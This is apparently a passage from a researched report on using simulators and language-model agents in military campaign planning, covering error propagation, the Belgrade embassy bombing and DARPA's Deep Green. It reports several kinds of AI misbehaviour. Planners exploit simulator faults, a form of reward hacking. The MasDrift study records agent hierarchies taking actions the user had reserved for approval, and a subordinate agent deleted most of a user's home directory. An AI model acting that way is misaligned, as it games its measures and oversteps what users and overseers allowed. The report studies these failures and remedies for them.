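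Lobel and Parr show that if a planner picks the plan with the highest simulator score, that plan can be worse than the best one by at most twice the largest error in any plan's score. Suppose the best plan would succeed 90 per cent of the time at sea but scores 64 in the simulator, while another would succeed only 39 per cent of the time but scores 65. Each score is off by 26 points, so the most the planner could lose is 52 points. Picking the second plan loses 51.

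### Why revision finds the simulator's faults

Repeated revision makes such bad choices more likely, because it favours plans that benefit from the simulator's mistakes. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) calls this "simulator exploitation". A model can be 99 per cent accurate on average and still fail on one crucial transition, which an optimiser can learn to visit repeatedly.

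For example, someone may have left a shallow strait out of the area that simulated submarines patrol. Few plans use the strait, so ordinary tests rarely reveal the mistake. Suppose one draft in 50 sends the convoys through it and succeeds in 80 per cent of simulated runs, although the true rate for every draft is 50 per cent. The chance that at least one draft uses the strait is 18 per cent if the planner tries 10 drafts and 87 per cent if the planner tries 100. A draft that uses it will almost certainly score highest, since the luckiest of 100 ordinary drafts averages only about 63 per cent over 100 runs. Fresh runs will also give about 80 per cent, because they contain the same mistake.

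Feedback speeds this up. If a language model is given the result "no losses in the strait", sending more convoys that way is a reasonable revision, even when the result comes from a fault in the program. The model can exploit the fault without detecting it or intending to cheat.

*Decision System Engineering* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which selecting among candidates with different biases favours bias as well as quality. It also cites a known result from AI training, in which the score a system optimises keeps rising while true quality peaks and then falls. A planner could therefore limit the number of revisions, but it is hard to know when to stop because the simulator's score does not show when true quality has peaked.

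Dann and colleagues propose deliberately searching for a simulator's faults. One program looks for the plan whose simulated and real results differ most, and another corrects the simulator at that point. In control tasks, this cut the prediction error in the regions that mattered by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. But the method needs real results for comparison. A laboratory can provide them for a robot, but a navy cannot test a convoy against enemy submarines before the war.

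### Coarse and fine simulators

Different levels of command need different amounts of detail from a simulator. A theatre staff may need to compare hundreds of plans over several weeks of fighting, while a captain needs to know whether a particular turn will avoid a torpedo. Modellers therefore use coarse simulators that treat a convoy or division as one unit and fine ones that track each ship or tank.

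Coarse and fine simulators can give different results for the same plan because the coarse one averages out an important detail. In the earlier escort example, six escorts provide 120 escort-days over 20 days. Five convoys need 100 escort-days, since each needs two escorts for ten days, including refuelling. A coarse simulator that only compares these totals will pass the plan. A fine one that tracks every ship will show that no escorts are free on day 7.

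A fine-grained simulator can also be the one that is wrong, because small errors in simulating each attack can compound and change the verdict on a campaign. Suppose each of five convoys faces ten attacks, and each attack has a 2 per cent chance of destroying it. At least four convoys then arrive 77 per cent of the time. If the simulator puts the chance at 4 per cent, the figure drops to 46 per cent. Davis and Blumenthal warned that adding up detailed simulations often produces implausibly high losses for this reason.

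They recommended adjusting the models in both directions, using detailed results to correct the coarse model and historical loss rates for whole formations to correct the detailed one, until the two agree. But the National Academies note that relating processes at different resolutions is conceptually very difficult and that few military researchers have tried to do it rigorously. Detailed models also often covered too little of a campaign to calibrate the coarser ones.

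A model with an intermediate level of detail can help. Davis, Bigelow and McEver (2000) describe one for studying how to halt an invading armoured force. It was less detailed than RAND's simulations of individual vehicles and weapons, but more detailed than the usual theatre models. Hillestad, Bennett and Moore (1996), in *Modeling for Campaign Analysis*, likewise recommended a set of models with different capabilities rather than one "supermodel".

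According to another article in War on the Rocks, detailed US simulations usually belong to one armed service and are authoritative only about that service's part of the fight. The Air Force, for example, may have to combine a precise model of its own aircraft with a rough model of the Navy's ships. DoD's testing manual warns that even accredited models can produce inconsistent or incorrect results when joined, because their assumptions differ, so the connections between models also need validation.

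### Remedies and their limits

A planner can revise its plan in one simulator and test the final version in a held-out simulator, which it has never used and which preferably comes from a different team. If the score drops from 80 per cent to 50, the plan may depend on a fault in the first simulator, or the second simulator may be wrong. Similar scores can also mislead, because both simulators may use the same faulty intelligence estimate of enemy submarines. In the US, the Defense Intelligence Agency has final authority to validate how models represent foreign forces, so one mistake there could reach many simulators. If planners keep revising a plan until it passes the second simulator, that simulator is no longer held out.

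**Varied assumptions.** In *Paradigm-Level Issues in M&S*, Davis (2010) urged modellers to take uncertainty seriously from the outset and to include "soft" factors such as the quality of leadership. For the convoys, analysts could vary the number of submarines, the reliability of their torpedoes and the date on which the port reopens. A plan that succeeds 72 per cent of the time against four submarines and 61 per cent against eight may be a better choice than one whose success rate drops from 85 to 30 per cent. But the number of combinations rises quickly. Six assumptions with three values each give 729 cases, or 72,900 runs at 100 runs per case. Analysts also cannot vary a factor that nobody thought to include, such as the missing mines.

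**Adaptive opponents.** If simulated submarines always wait on the northern route, the planner will learn to send everything south. Davis and Blumenthal wanted adaptive tactics for both sides because scripts teach stereotypes and encourage complacency. A program that searches for the enemy's best reply is a much harder test. But it can also make a good plan look bad by exploiting the simulator's faults, for instance by firing torpedoes through an island that the simulator fails to treat as solid.

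Language models can also play the enemy. *Playing the Adversary* (2026), a report by George Mason University's National Security Institute (NSI) on an Arctic defence wargame, examined AI models in the role of Russia. Even with instructions that reflected Russian priorities and institutions, the models tended to act very rationally and could underrepresent leaders' psychology and political volatility. A plan that achieves deterrence in simulation may therefore fail against a frightened or reckless leader.

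**Comparison with exercises.** Exercises with real ships and crews reveal delays and misunderstandings that programmers left out of the simulator. But exercises are expensive, and a few results provide little evidence about whether a predicted chance of success is accurate. If a simulator gives a plan a 70 per cent chance of success, one failed exercise would not be very surprising. Even ten exercises would leave a standard error of 14 percentage points in the observed success rate. Analysts learn more from things they can observe many times in each exercise, such as sailing speeds, refuelling times and the distances at which sonar detects a submarine.

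Exercises are also simulations of war, with their own omissions. Davis and Blumenthal called traditional exercises scripted and narrow. The omissions are especially large for nuclear war. Air University's *Modernizing Nuclear Wargaming, Simulation Realism, and the Lessons Learned Pipeline* notes that in many nuclear exercises, wargames and simulations, the organisers either prevent escalation or stop as soon as nuclear hostilities begin. Comparing a simulator with those exercises therefore doesn't test how well it represents what happens after nuclear hostilities begin.

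## How errors pass from one level to the next

Mistakes pass from one planning level to the next along with the plans. An error can start with a misread aim at the strategic level, a wrong estimate at the tactical level, or a false figure in data that every level uses. A sound plan can also go out of date while units are still carrying it out. Each of these problems needs a different check.

### A misread aim passed down as a precise task

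The aim in the island example is to land 6,000 tonnes within 20 days. The theatre planner turns this into "at least four convoys in port by day 20", which is equivalent only if the convoys arrive full. If the tactical planners leave 300 tonnes per convoy behind so that the ships can sail faster, four convoys may arrive on time with 4,800 tonnes in total, which completes the units' task but leaves the island short.

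Planners at the lower level have little reason to suspect a mistake, because their task specifies a number and a date and their plan meets both. The plan will also get a full score in a simulator that counts convoys. To catch the error, someone has to add up the tonnes in the detailed plan and compare the total directly with the original aim, not with the task set by the level in between.

Longer chains give more chances for such slips. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a simple formula. If each handoff loses a share ε of the original intent, the share lost after k handoffs is:

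1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

If each handoff loses 3 per cent, 14 per cent is lost after five handoffs and 26 per cent after ten. The 3 per cent is only an illustration, and the formula assumes that no later agent repairs the loss.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MasDrift*, measured a related loss by giving language-model agents 600 office tasks in which the user reserved certain actions for approval. For example, an agent might have to prepare a batch of payments but not issue them. Single agents took a reserved action in at most 1 per cent of tasks. The figure rose to 2.7 per cent with one level of supervising agents and 19.8 per cent with three. The deeper hierarchy also completed slightly more of the required work, so the handoffs preserved the goals better than the limits. Depth may not be the only cause, because the number of workers also rose from two to eight.

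Errors have also passed between levels outside tests. According to Xu and colleagues, in July 2026 a user asked a coding agent to clean up one project folder, and a subordinate agent deleted most of the user's home directory.

For the island, the limit most at risk is the ban on attacking ports in the enemy's home territory. An order to "clear submarines from the northern route" does not include that ban, and an agent could carry out the order very effectively by striking the submarines' base.

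Xu and colleagues tried two remedies. Checking every pending action against the user's original request reduced unauthorised actions with every model they tested, and lowered task completion by only 1.6 percentage points overall. Passing a list of permissions down from agent to agent worked much worse, because it blocked necessary work and lowered completion by up to 36 points. The first remedy may be harder to apply in war, because a strategic directive rarely lists the tactical actions it rules out, whereas each office task stated what the agents could not do.

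### A wrong estimate passed up into the campaign plan

Errors also travel upward. Suppose the tactical staff reports that each convoy has a 0.8 chance of arriving. If the convoys' fates are independent, the chance that at least four of the five arrive is:

5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.74

If the true chance per convoy is 0.7, the same calculation gives a campaign forecast of 0.53. A 10-point error in the tactical estimate becomes a 21-point error in the campaign forecast. The theatre commander would need a sixth convoy to bring the forecast back to 0.74.

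The independence assumption matters a good deal. Convoys might share a fate, for instance if the enemy has broken the code that all of them use. In the extreme case, either all five arrive or none does:

| Chance of arrival per convoy | At least four arrive, independent fates | At least four arrive, one shared fate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.8 |
| 0.7 | 0.53 | 0.7 |
| 0.6 | 0.34 | 0.6 |

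If the convoys all survive or sink together, the campaign forecast is off by the same 10 points as the tactical estimate. Real convoys would fall between this case and fully independent losses, so the tactical staff should report what could sink several convoys at once as well as each convoy's chance of being sunk.

Waiting for results is a poor way to check the estimate, because measuring an arrival rate of 0.8 with a standard error of 5 percentage points would take 64 convoys, and the island has only five. The theatre planner should instead ask for a range and test the plan at the low end. If the plan is acceptable at 0.8 but not at 0.7, the staff knows to examine the arrival rate before the first convoy sails.

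Often the estimate is wrong because the planner lacks facts that the units have. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a hypothetical air mission that needs four missiles of one type. The planning software finds two available pilots and two aircraft that can carry two missiles each. It has no data on whether the pilots are qualified to use the missile, because the squadron holds that information. If they are not, the mission has no usable missiles. A phone call to the squadron would catch this error, but an automated chain will make that check only if a designer has built it in. *Beyond Targeting* also reports that much of the US military's data on its own ammunition, aircraft and crews is in individual units' spreadsheets and slides.

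Tests of language-model agents suggest that a planner should not assume its plans will be carried out well. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), agents given high-level plans written by people completed only 36.4 per cent of their tasks on websites. *Multi²* (2026) classified the causes of failure in a two-level system working in a simulated household. The planner's subgoals caused 2 of 54 failures on familiar kinds of task and 4 of 68 on unfamiliar ones, and most of the rest came from execution. A campaign planner that checked only the quality of its own plans would miss execution failures like these.

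### One error in every check

Designers often add checks to make a chain safer. If three independent checks each catch 80 per cent of faults, the share that gets past all of them is:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

That is 0.8 per cent. But suppose the convoys' ships need 9 metres of water, and a database lists the island's port as 11 metres deep when silt has reduced it to 7. The planner, the simulator and a reviewing model all use the 11-metre figure, so none of them catches the error, however well each one works.

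Even a small proportion of such faults undoes most of the benefit. If one fault in ten lies in data that all three checks share, 10.7 per cent of faults get through. A fourth check of the same kind reduces this only to 10.1 per cent.

Checks can share errors without sharing a database, because language models tend to make the same mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that two checkers both accept a false claim:

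p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each checker accepts false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Two checkers that each accept 20 per cent of false claims will both accept 4 per cent of them if their errors are independent, 8.8 per cent if the correlation is 0.3, and 20 per cent if it is 1.

Using models from different developers did little to reduce shared errors when Gorbett and colleagues tried it with 15 models, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With a second way of reading the verdicts, such pairing raised that rate slightly. Choosing more accurate checkers made more difference than choosing checkers from different families.

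Voting can also fail when models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 per cent correctly. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they agreed more often if they were more accurate models.

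A useful check on the port depth therefore needs a different source, such as a recent survey or a harbour pilot who worked there last month. Designers can look for gaps by listing where each check gets its data. If all the data on a fact originally comes from the same database entry, the chain has only one check on that fact, however many programs it includes.

### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

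On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring about 20 embassy staff. The intended target was the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement (FDSP), a Yugoslav military procurement agency about 300 metres away. No AI was involved, but the case shows how one wrong location can pass through a chain of reviews.

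In *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999), CIA director George Tenet told a committee of Congress how the error began. The CIA had a street address for the FDSP headquarters, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but the air force needed coordinates. An intelligence officer consulted three maps, from 1989, 1996 and 1997, but none showed the headquarters or the embassy's new location.

The officer then used a method that soldiers learn for navigating on land. The State Department's *State Dept. Report on Accidental Bombing of Chinese Embassy* (1999) describes the steps. The officer marked two hotels and a party headquarters with known addresses, about a mile east of Bulevar Umetnosti, and drew lines from them to the boulevard to estimate where the same street numbers would fall. This works only if parallel streets are numbered alike. These were not, so the method gave a precise location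 for the wrong building.

Staff next checked whether any embassies, hospitals or schools stood nearby. The Chinese embassy had moved in 1996, but every database that listed it still gave the old site, about four miles away. According to the State Department, the list of targets and the list of buildings to avoid "were not independently constructed", so the outdated entry appeared in both. American officials had visited the new building, and its address was in the phone book and a 1997 intelligence report, but nobody had copied it into the databases.

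Several reviews followed. Participants in three meetings at the CIA discussed the target without asking how the officer had located it. The European Command compared the coordinates on the target sheet with those in a database, where analysts had entered the same coordinates. Tenet called this a circular process. The package contained no warning that the coordinates were approximate, so reviewers in Europe and at the Pentagon took the location as established.

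In *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999* (1999), Deputy Defence Secretary John Hamre gave the Pentagon's account of the bombing. Senior officers who approved targets asked whether a target was legitimate, what military purpose it served and what else the bombs might damage. They did not normally ask how anyone had found the coordinates. Hamre believed they would have questioned the location if the target folder had included the method, and suggested adding it in future.

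One intelligence officer doubted that the target was the FDSP headquarters. He had come across the target by chance and remembered that the FDSP was a block away. On 4 May he telephoned an officer at the task force in Naples. That evening he found information that supported his view, but he left for a training course without passing it on. When he returned on 7 May, he learned that the building was on that night's list. He called Naples again, but the aircraft was already on its way. The officers there understood him to mean that the building might not be the headquarters but was still a legitimate FDSP target.

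All three accounts come from the government responsible for the bombing. The Independent reported that China rejected the explanation. According to the American account, the many reviews relied on the same few facts, and the people who knew better did not take part in the reviews. Hamre said this was the only such mistake among more than 900 targets. That low error rate may have made matters worse, since earlier successes had given everyone confidence in the procedures, according to the State Department report.

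### An old plan in a new situation

A plan that was right when the commander approved it can be wrong by the time units carry it out. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, American air planners work on a 72-hour cycle, and in those three days a target can move or a runway can close. If there is a 5 per cent chance each day that some assumption behind the convoy plan fails, the chance that at least one has failed is 14 per cent after three days and 40 per cent after ten.

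Tests before approval cannot find this error because it does not exist yet. The check has to come during execution, preferably just before an irreversible step. Orders can help by listing the assumptions they depend on and when each was last confirmed. For example, Convoy 4 might sail only if a report from the past 12 hours shows that the port is open and the route is clear of mines. A convoy keeping radio silence cannot ask for such a report later, so its orders should also say what to do without one. The wargame aircraft that kept bombing empty positions had no such instruction.

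Corrections can also go wrong. In *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026), language-model agents generally did worse when users replaced or withdrew instructions partway through a task. Performance fell much less in equally long conversations without such changes, so length alone does not explain the decline. In tasks that involved calling software functions, a common mistake was putting the new value in the wrong place. Similarly, a convoy planner told that convoy 4 will sail two days late might apply the delay to convoy 5.

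Corrections also require more rework as other work builds on the old version. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted an error in a team of agents and corrected it at different times. By step 2 the team had produced an average of one round of contaminated work, and by step 6 an average of 3.9. These figures count the contaminated work but don't measure how hard it was to repair. For the convoys, the accumulated work would include escort schedules, fuel deliveries and orders to crews. Changing the sailing date in the theatre plan would not update any of them.

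### Measured error spread among agents

The largest of these comparisons, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), tested 260 combinations of model, team structure and task set. The tasks covered financial analysis, web research, office work, coding, computer administration and a crafting game. Single agents and teams had the same tools and similar computing budgets. Agents in the "independent" teams worked separately, and a program joined their answers without comparing them. The "centralised" teams had a coordinator that assigned the work and checked it.

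The paper reports that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are easy to misread. They estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the text the agents produced along the way. The share of tasks that failed, calculated here from the paper's average success rates, varied far less:

| Arrangement | Reported error amplification | Tasks failed |
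|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 53% |
| Independent agents | 17.2 | 63% |
| Central coordinator | 4.4 | 54% |
| Debate among equals | 7.8 | 52% |
| Coordinator plus debate | 5.1 | 55% |

Independent teams therefore failed about 1.2 times as often as single agents, and the other teams failed about as often. The independent agents also exchanged no messages, so the 17.2 reflects uncorrected mistakes rather than errors passed from one agent to another.

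Centralised teams did 81 per cent better than single agents at financial analysis, which agents can divide into separate questions. But in the crafting game, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39 to 70 per cent. Kim and colleagues attribute this to teams using their limited budget for messages. Campaign planning includes both kinds of task. Several agents can study the enemy's ports, submarines and aircraft separately, but five convoys that share six escorts need one consistent schedule.

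A coordinator can correct its workers' mistakes, but it can also spread its own. Xie and colleagues planted an outdated notice about a change of data source in two centralised systems. Every agent came to rely on the notice when the coordinator received it, but when a worker received it, only 10 per cent of agents did in one system and 16 per cent in the other. The researchers had written the notice into the receiving agent's standing instructions, which probably made it more believable than an ordinary message.

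*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared errors in shared information with errors that reached a single agent. The study used three models and six team structures, including hierarchies and voting, on questions that require facts from several documents. False information lowered accuracy by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when all the agents received it, and by about 2 to 4 points when only one did. The largest model was the most accurate without false information, but its teams lost 21 to 33 points when every agent received it. The shared error resembles the port-depth problem, and the results suggest that staff with little time should check the facts that every level uses before they check any one agent's work.

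These percentages should not be applied to a military headquarters. Xie and colleagues and Yu and colleagues planted their errors, so their results show how far an error spreads, not how often one occurs. Their tasks took minutes or hours, had known answers and involved no enemy trying to supply false information. Unlike the teams in these studies, a military chain would also have a simulator, which can reject a schedule that uses the same escort twice, and an officer at an approval point, who may know that the port has silted up.

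The patterns are more likely to carry over than the numbers, because the patterns depend mainly on who reads whose output. A theatre planner whose orders go to every unit is in the same position as the coordinator in Xie and colleagues' test. The office tasks in *MasDrift* are probably the closest match to staff work, since they involve preparing an action that someone else must authorise. The crafting game is a weaker guide to campaign planning because it took a single agent only a few steps. The models that Kim and colleagues tested also date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may coordinate better.

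## Earlier research programmes that tested plans in simulation

US Army researchers were using simulation to deal with outdated plans well before language models could write orders. They wanted software that would keep simulating what might happen next during an operation, so that a commander had another option ready when the first plan stopped working. From 2008 to 2011, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded a large attempt to build such software, called Deep Green. DARPA developed Deep Green for brigades and battalions, so its record is evidence about the tactical level and the links within it, not about campaigns.

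### Anticipatory planning

A staff normally compares a few plans, picks one, and has to improvise when the enemy does something the plan didn't cover. Wass de Czege, a retired general, proposed what he called anticipatory planning, which treats planning and execution as a single process and keeps many options open for as long as possible. Hill (2001), in *Anticipatory Planning with Agents Using Genetic Algorithms and Simulation*, built a prototype to support this approach.

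In Hill's system the plan is a tree. Each node is a state of the battle, real or predicted, and each branch is a combination of friendly and enemy actions that leads to the next state. Such trees grow quickly. If each side has three options at every decision point, nine branches leave each one, and after four decision points the tree has 9⁴ = 6,561 end points.

Much of the design therefore concerns where to direct effort. Programs called execution monitors each watch one node, simulating forward from the latest actual situation and recommending replanning if the result differs too much from the state planned for that node. Another program ranks these recommendations. Planning programs then search for new branches with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidates, drops the weaker ones, and makes new candidates by combining and altering the rest.

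Hill tested the prototype on events that followed a branch already in the tree, events that left the tree and later rejoined it, and events that left it permanently. The "actual" events also came from a simulation, so the tests could show whether the software noticed a departure from the plan, but not whether its predictions would hold in a real battle.

In the acknowledgements, Hill thanks a fellow doctoral student named John Surdu. An army colonel with the same name later managed Deep Green, which shares many of the prototype's ideas.

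### From a sketch to task nodes

Surdu had served in a brigade headquarters where events often overturned plans before anyone could carry them out. Before the programme began, he described his goals in *Deep Green Helps Warriors Plan Ahead*, an article from AFCEA, a US association for military communications. Deep Green was to analyse three options for each side and present the results in under 30 minutes by the end of the first phase, and in three minutes by the end of the third.

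DARPA had two teams compete, one led by the defence company BAE Systems and the other by the technology contractor SAIC. A third company, Applied Research Associates, ran the tests.

The process began with a drawing. A commander sketched the plan on a touch screen while explaining it aloud, and software called Commander's Associate converted the sketch and speech into a form that a simulator could read. SAIC's design for the simulator, called SimPath, appears in a 2008 paper by Pratt, Franceschini and colleagues, *A Multi Threaded and Resolution Approach to Simulated Futures Evaluation*. It represents a plan as a series of task nodes. For one of the island convoys, a node might look like this:

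| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Activity | Sail to the island by the northern route |
| Resources | Convoy 2 and two escorts |
| Precondition | Both escorts have full fuel tanks |
| Estimated duration | 4 days |
| Stopping condition | Arrival in port, or contact with a submarine |
| Percent complete | 25 |
| Next tasks and their likelihoods | Unload, 0.8; evade the submarine, 0.2 |

A stopping condition can be a time, a place, a meeting with another unit or an event such as enemy fire. It works much like the stopping condition of an "option" in reinforcement learning. SAIC's engineers also did not allow a task to contain a decision that could lead to different follow-on tasks. If a convoy might turn south halfway, the designer has to split the voyage into two tasks there. This rule keeps each task simple but produces a great many of them.

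### A graph of possible futures

The commander's plan starts as a single sequence of tasks. SimPath runs it against at least one enemy course of action and adds a path to a "futures graph" for each way the plan could continue. For example, a convoy may take either of two channels, or meet a submarine and have to break off. Paths can loop back, as when a unit has to clear a building again because the enemy has returned. They can also lead to dead ends, from which no remaining task reaches the goal.

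Whenever a task ends or an event interrupts it, a part of the program called the branch-chooser decides how to proceed. It can let the simulator use a fixed or random result and add no branch. It can also prune the path by stopping the simulation there and recording why. If the path continues, the branch-chooser also decides how much detail to simulate next.

The likelihood of a path is the product of the likelihoods of the steps along it. Suppose convoy 2 has a 0.2 chance of having to evade a submarine and, if it does, a 0.5 chance of still reaching port. The path through evasion to port then has a likelihood of 0.1. SimPath estimates such likelihoods by running each path many times.

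SimPath saves computing time by copying a running simulation at each branch point instead of restarting it from the beginning. If a 20-day operation splits into four futures on day 12, separate runs would need 80 simulated days. SimPath simulates the first 12 days once and the last 8 days four times, for a total of 44.

Researchers at the University of Southern California, who worked for SAIC on the programme, looked for another way to reduce computation. USC Information Sciences Institute's *Beyond Chess* explains that military units, unlike chess pieces, move continuously, so a program cannot simply list the positions after each turn. The researchers' software calculated when the units' current activities would next interfere with each other or finish, and looked for decisions only at those moments. For instance, if a convoy and a submarine are 150 nautical miles apart and approach each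 other at a combined 15 knots, one division shows that they will meet in 10 hours, which avoids simulating 600 one-minute steps. The researchers tried this in a simple computer game called Arena War, where the player could specify both the plan and the opponents' expected behaviour, though a real enemy's behaviour would be much harder to specify in advance.

### How much detail for each branch

Even with these savings, Deep Green could not simulate every soldier and tank on every path. SAIC's engineers therefore planned to use three kinds of model, a form of multi-resolution modelling:

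- **Entity models** represent individual tanks, soldiers and aircraft. They would run in OneSAF, an existing US Army simulator.
- **Aggregate models** treat a platoon or company as one object and calculate its losses with Lanchester equations, in which each side's losses depend on the other side's strength.
- **Qualitative models** use a rough map and simple comparisons of strength. The engineers compare them to the board game Risk.

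The choice between them depended on how likely a future was and how far ahead it lay. Two "plan horizons" divided the future into near, middle and far periods:

| Likelihood of the future | Near | Middle | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | Entity | Aggregate | Qualitative |
| 25–50% | Aggregate | Qualitative | Qualitative |
| Below 25% | Qualitative | Qualitative | Qualitative |

The percentages were placeholders, and the paper reports no test of whether this was a good way to divide the work. With these values, a plan would lose detail quickly. If each task has a 0.8 chance of leading to the next one as planned, the likelihood of the intended path is 51 per cent after three tasks, 41 per cent after four and 21 per cent after seven, by which point even the commander's own plan would be running in the Risk-like model.

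The table also leaves out consequences, which is a more serious weakness. Pratt and colleagues write that planners need to consider some unlikely futures because the results would be severe, and their graph let commanders mark tasks as desirable, borderline or undesirable. But those marks don't affect which model is chosen. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the enemy has broken the convoys' code and will find all five. That future could decide the campaign, but it would get the crudest simulation. A simple alternative would be to multiply likelihood by the number of convoys at stake. A 10 per cent chance of losing five convoys would then count as much as a 50 per cent chance of losing one.

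The engineers planned to add a module for some unlikely states, drawing on another DARPA programme, RAID (Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making). The module would simulate local fights using past patterns of behaviour, including whether people tend to fight or run and whether fighters hide among civilians. This would make the rough model less mechanical, though past patterns may be a poor guide to an enemy who has changed tactics.

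### Reports from the field

Once an operation began, a component called Crystal Ball was to compare the futures graph with incoming reports. Pratt and Franceschini (2009), in *Use of Modeling and Simulation in Time-Critical Planning/Replanning*, set out the steps for a system built around the same kind of graph. The software compares each report with the database. If the report confirms known facts, the software only updates the database. If the report contains new information or contradicts known facts, the software also reruns the models, but only for the parts of the graph that depend on the changed fact. For example, a report of two more submarines on the northern route would trigger new runs only for the paths that go north.

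Each report carries a confidence score and an expiry date. For example, a satellite fix on a vehicle is more accurate than a soldier's estimate, but after several hours both are about equally useful because the vehicle has probably moved. The design also needs reports in a fixed format. Pratt and Franceschini assumed that software would reliably convert ordinary messages into it, which they called a "leap of faith".

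After the rerun, the software checks whether the current plan is still viable. Pratt and Franceschini thought it could also select a new plan by itself, but argued that a person should make that choice.

Deep Green was also supposed to warn commanders before they ran out of choices. According to AFCEA, if a bad future began to overtake a good one, the system would prompt the commander for options that might restore the good one. It would also drop futures that had become very unlikely. Dropping them saves effort, but it also removes their options, which the commander may need if the likelihoods were wrong. For example, a simulator that leaves out a minefield will keep the path through it and may discard the detour.

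Before the Deep Green software existed, Surdu could not say how much warning it would give. One of the programme's measures was whether the warning came early enough for a commander and staff to do better with the system than without it. DARPA's later budget entries for the programme do not include a result for that measure.

### One level at a time

Pratt and colleagues assumed a plan at a single level of command. They acknowledged that each task can contain several subordinate plans, but left the hierarchical version to later work. They also ignored the plans of neighbouring units, except at points where units had to synchronise. They wrote that they could do this "without loss of generality", and the 2009 paper repeats the assumption.

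That is reasonable for the data format, since a task node could contain another graph, but less so for the predictions. For example, a futures graph for convoy 4 alone would not show that the first three convoys had taken all the escorts, unless someone had entered this as a synchronisation point.

DARPA later extended the work. Its *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2012) lists Deep Green systems at brigade and battalion level "coordinating among themselves" as a fiscal year 2011 achievement. The entry does not describe what the two systems exchanged or what happened when a battalion could not carry out the brigade's plan.

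### Turning orders into code

*Encoding Plans Using the Military Scenario Definition Language (MSDL)* (Arcila and Reece, 2010), written by the programme's test contractor, describes the difficulties of trying to give both development teams the same test plans. Retired or serving officers would normally explain such plans to each other with a sketch and a page of text, but the simulators had to run them with no human operator to interpret an order.

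The existing standard language could describe where units were at the start but not what they should do next, so the contractors spent months extending it with tasks, conditions and several levels of subtasks. Military experts then wrote more than 20 brigade plans. The test team converted these into the extended language by hand, asking the experts about anything ambiguous and replacing whatever the language could not express.

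Some ordinary military instructions were hard to express in the language. It had no condition for "seize", so the team defined the term as a friendly unit entering the objective with no enemy platoon active there. Many plans also sent the brigade's reserve to help either of two units if one fell below 70 per cent strength, with priority for one of them. This instruction needed two decision points, and each had to check both units, because otherwise the reserve might go to the lower-priority unit when both were in trouble. A convoy plan would have the same problem if two damaged convoys needed the only spare escort.

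Clerical errors could also stop the system. If someone deleted an objective from the map but a task still referred to it, the software would search for it in an endless loop. The team wrote scripts to find such errors.

Arcila and Reece concluded that writing conditional orders is essentially programming, with all the usual risks of software development. They could not tell whether their approach fully worked, because the first-phase simulation was too immature to run all the brigade plans, especially those with complicated conditions. Plans with such conditions mattered most for Deep Green, which was meant to prepare for events that might or might not happen.

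Language models can now do much of this translation, but an order can still leave out which unit has priority. If the model makes a plausible guess, the test team may not notice an ambiguity that they would otherwise have asked the officer to clarify.

### Why people wrote the options

Deep Green's designers expected people to propose most of the plans. DARPA's original call for proposals, quoted at length in Defense Industry Daily's *DARPA's Commander's Aid*, stated, "Leaders from the field generally do not want machine-generated courses of action." This statement is evidence of what DARPA had heard from officers, but the quoted passages mention no survey or experiment.

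DARPA still intended to fund a few modest efforts to generate plans automatically. At first the software would make "clever mutations" of plans that people had written, and in the long term both people and computers would produce options. The call for proposals listed RAID among the technologies that might help. DARPA tested RAID against human staffs in separate experiments, and Deep Green's record does not show how well RAID did.

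Leaving the first drafts to people limits the simulation loop to ideas that officers already have, but it also reduces the risk that a plan will exploit a fault in the simulator. With three drafts instead of 100, the chance that at least one uses the strait that the simulator wrongly shows as unpatrolled in the earlier example falls from 87 to 6 per cent. Automatic mutations would add variety but bring back some of that risk.

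In the 2020s, DARPA's SCEPTER programme (Strategic Chaos Engine for Planning, Tactics, Experimentation and Resiliency) aimed to have machines generate military strategies and test them in simulation.

### How Deep Green ended

Two budget documents, published a year apart, show how the plans for Deep Green shrank. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2011) describes what the agency intended, and the 2012 edition reports what followed:

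| | Planned in February 2011 | Reported in February 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Funding, fiscal year 2011 | $13.7 million | $5.6 million |
| Field exercises, fiscal year 2011 | Virtual and live | Virtual |
| Funding, fiscal year 2012 | $4.2 million | None |
| Work in fiscal year 2012 | Add the technology to systems in service; test it against a live, intelligent enemy; transfer it to the Army | None listed |

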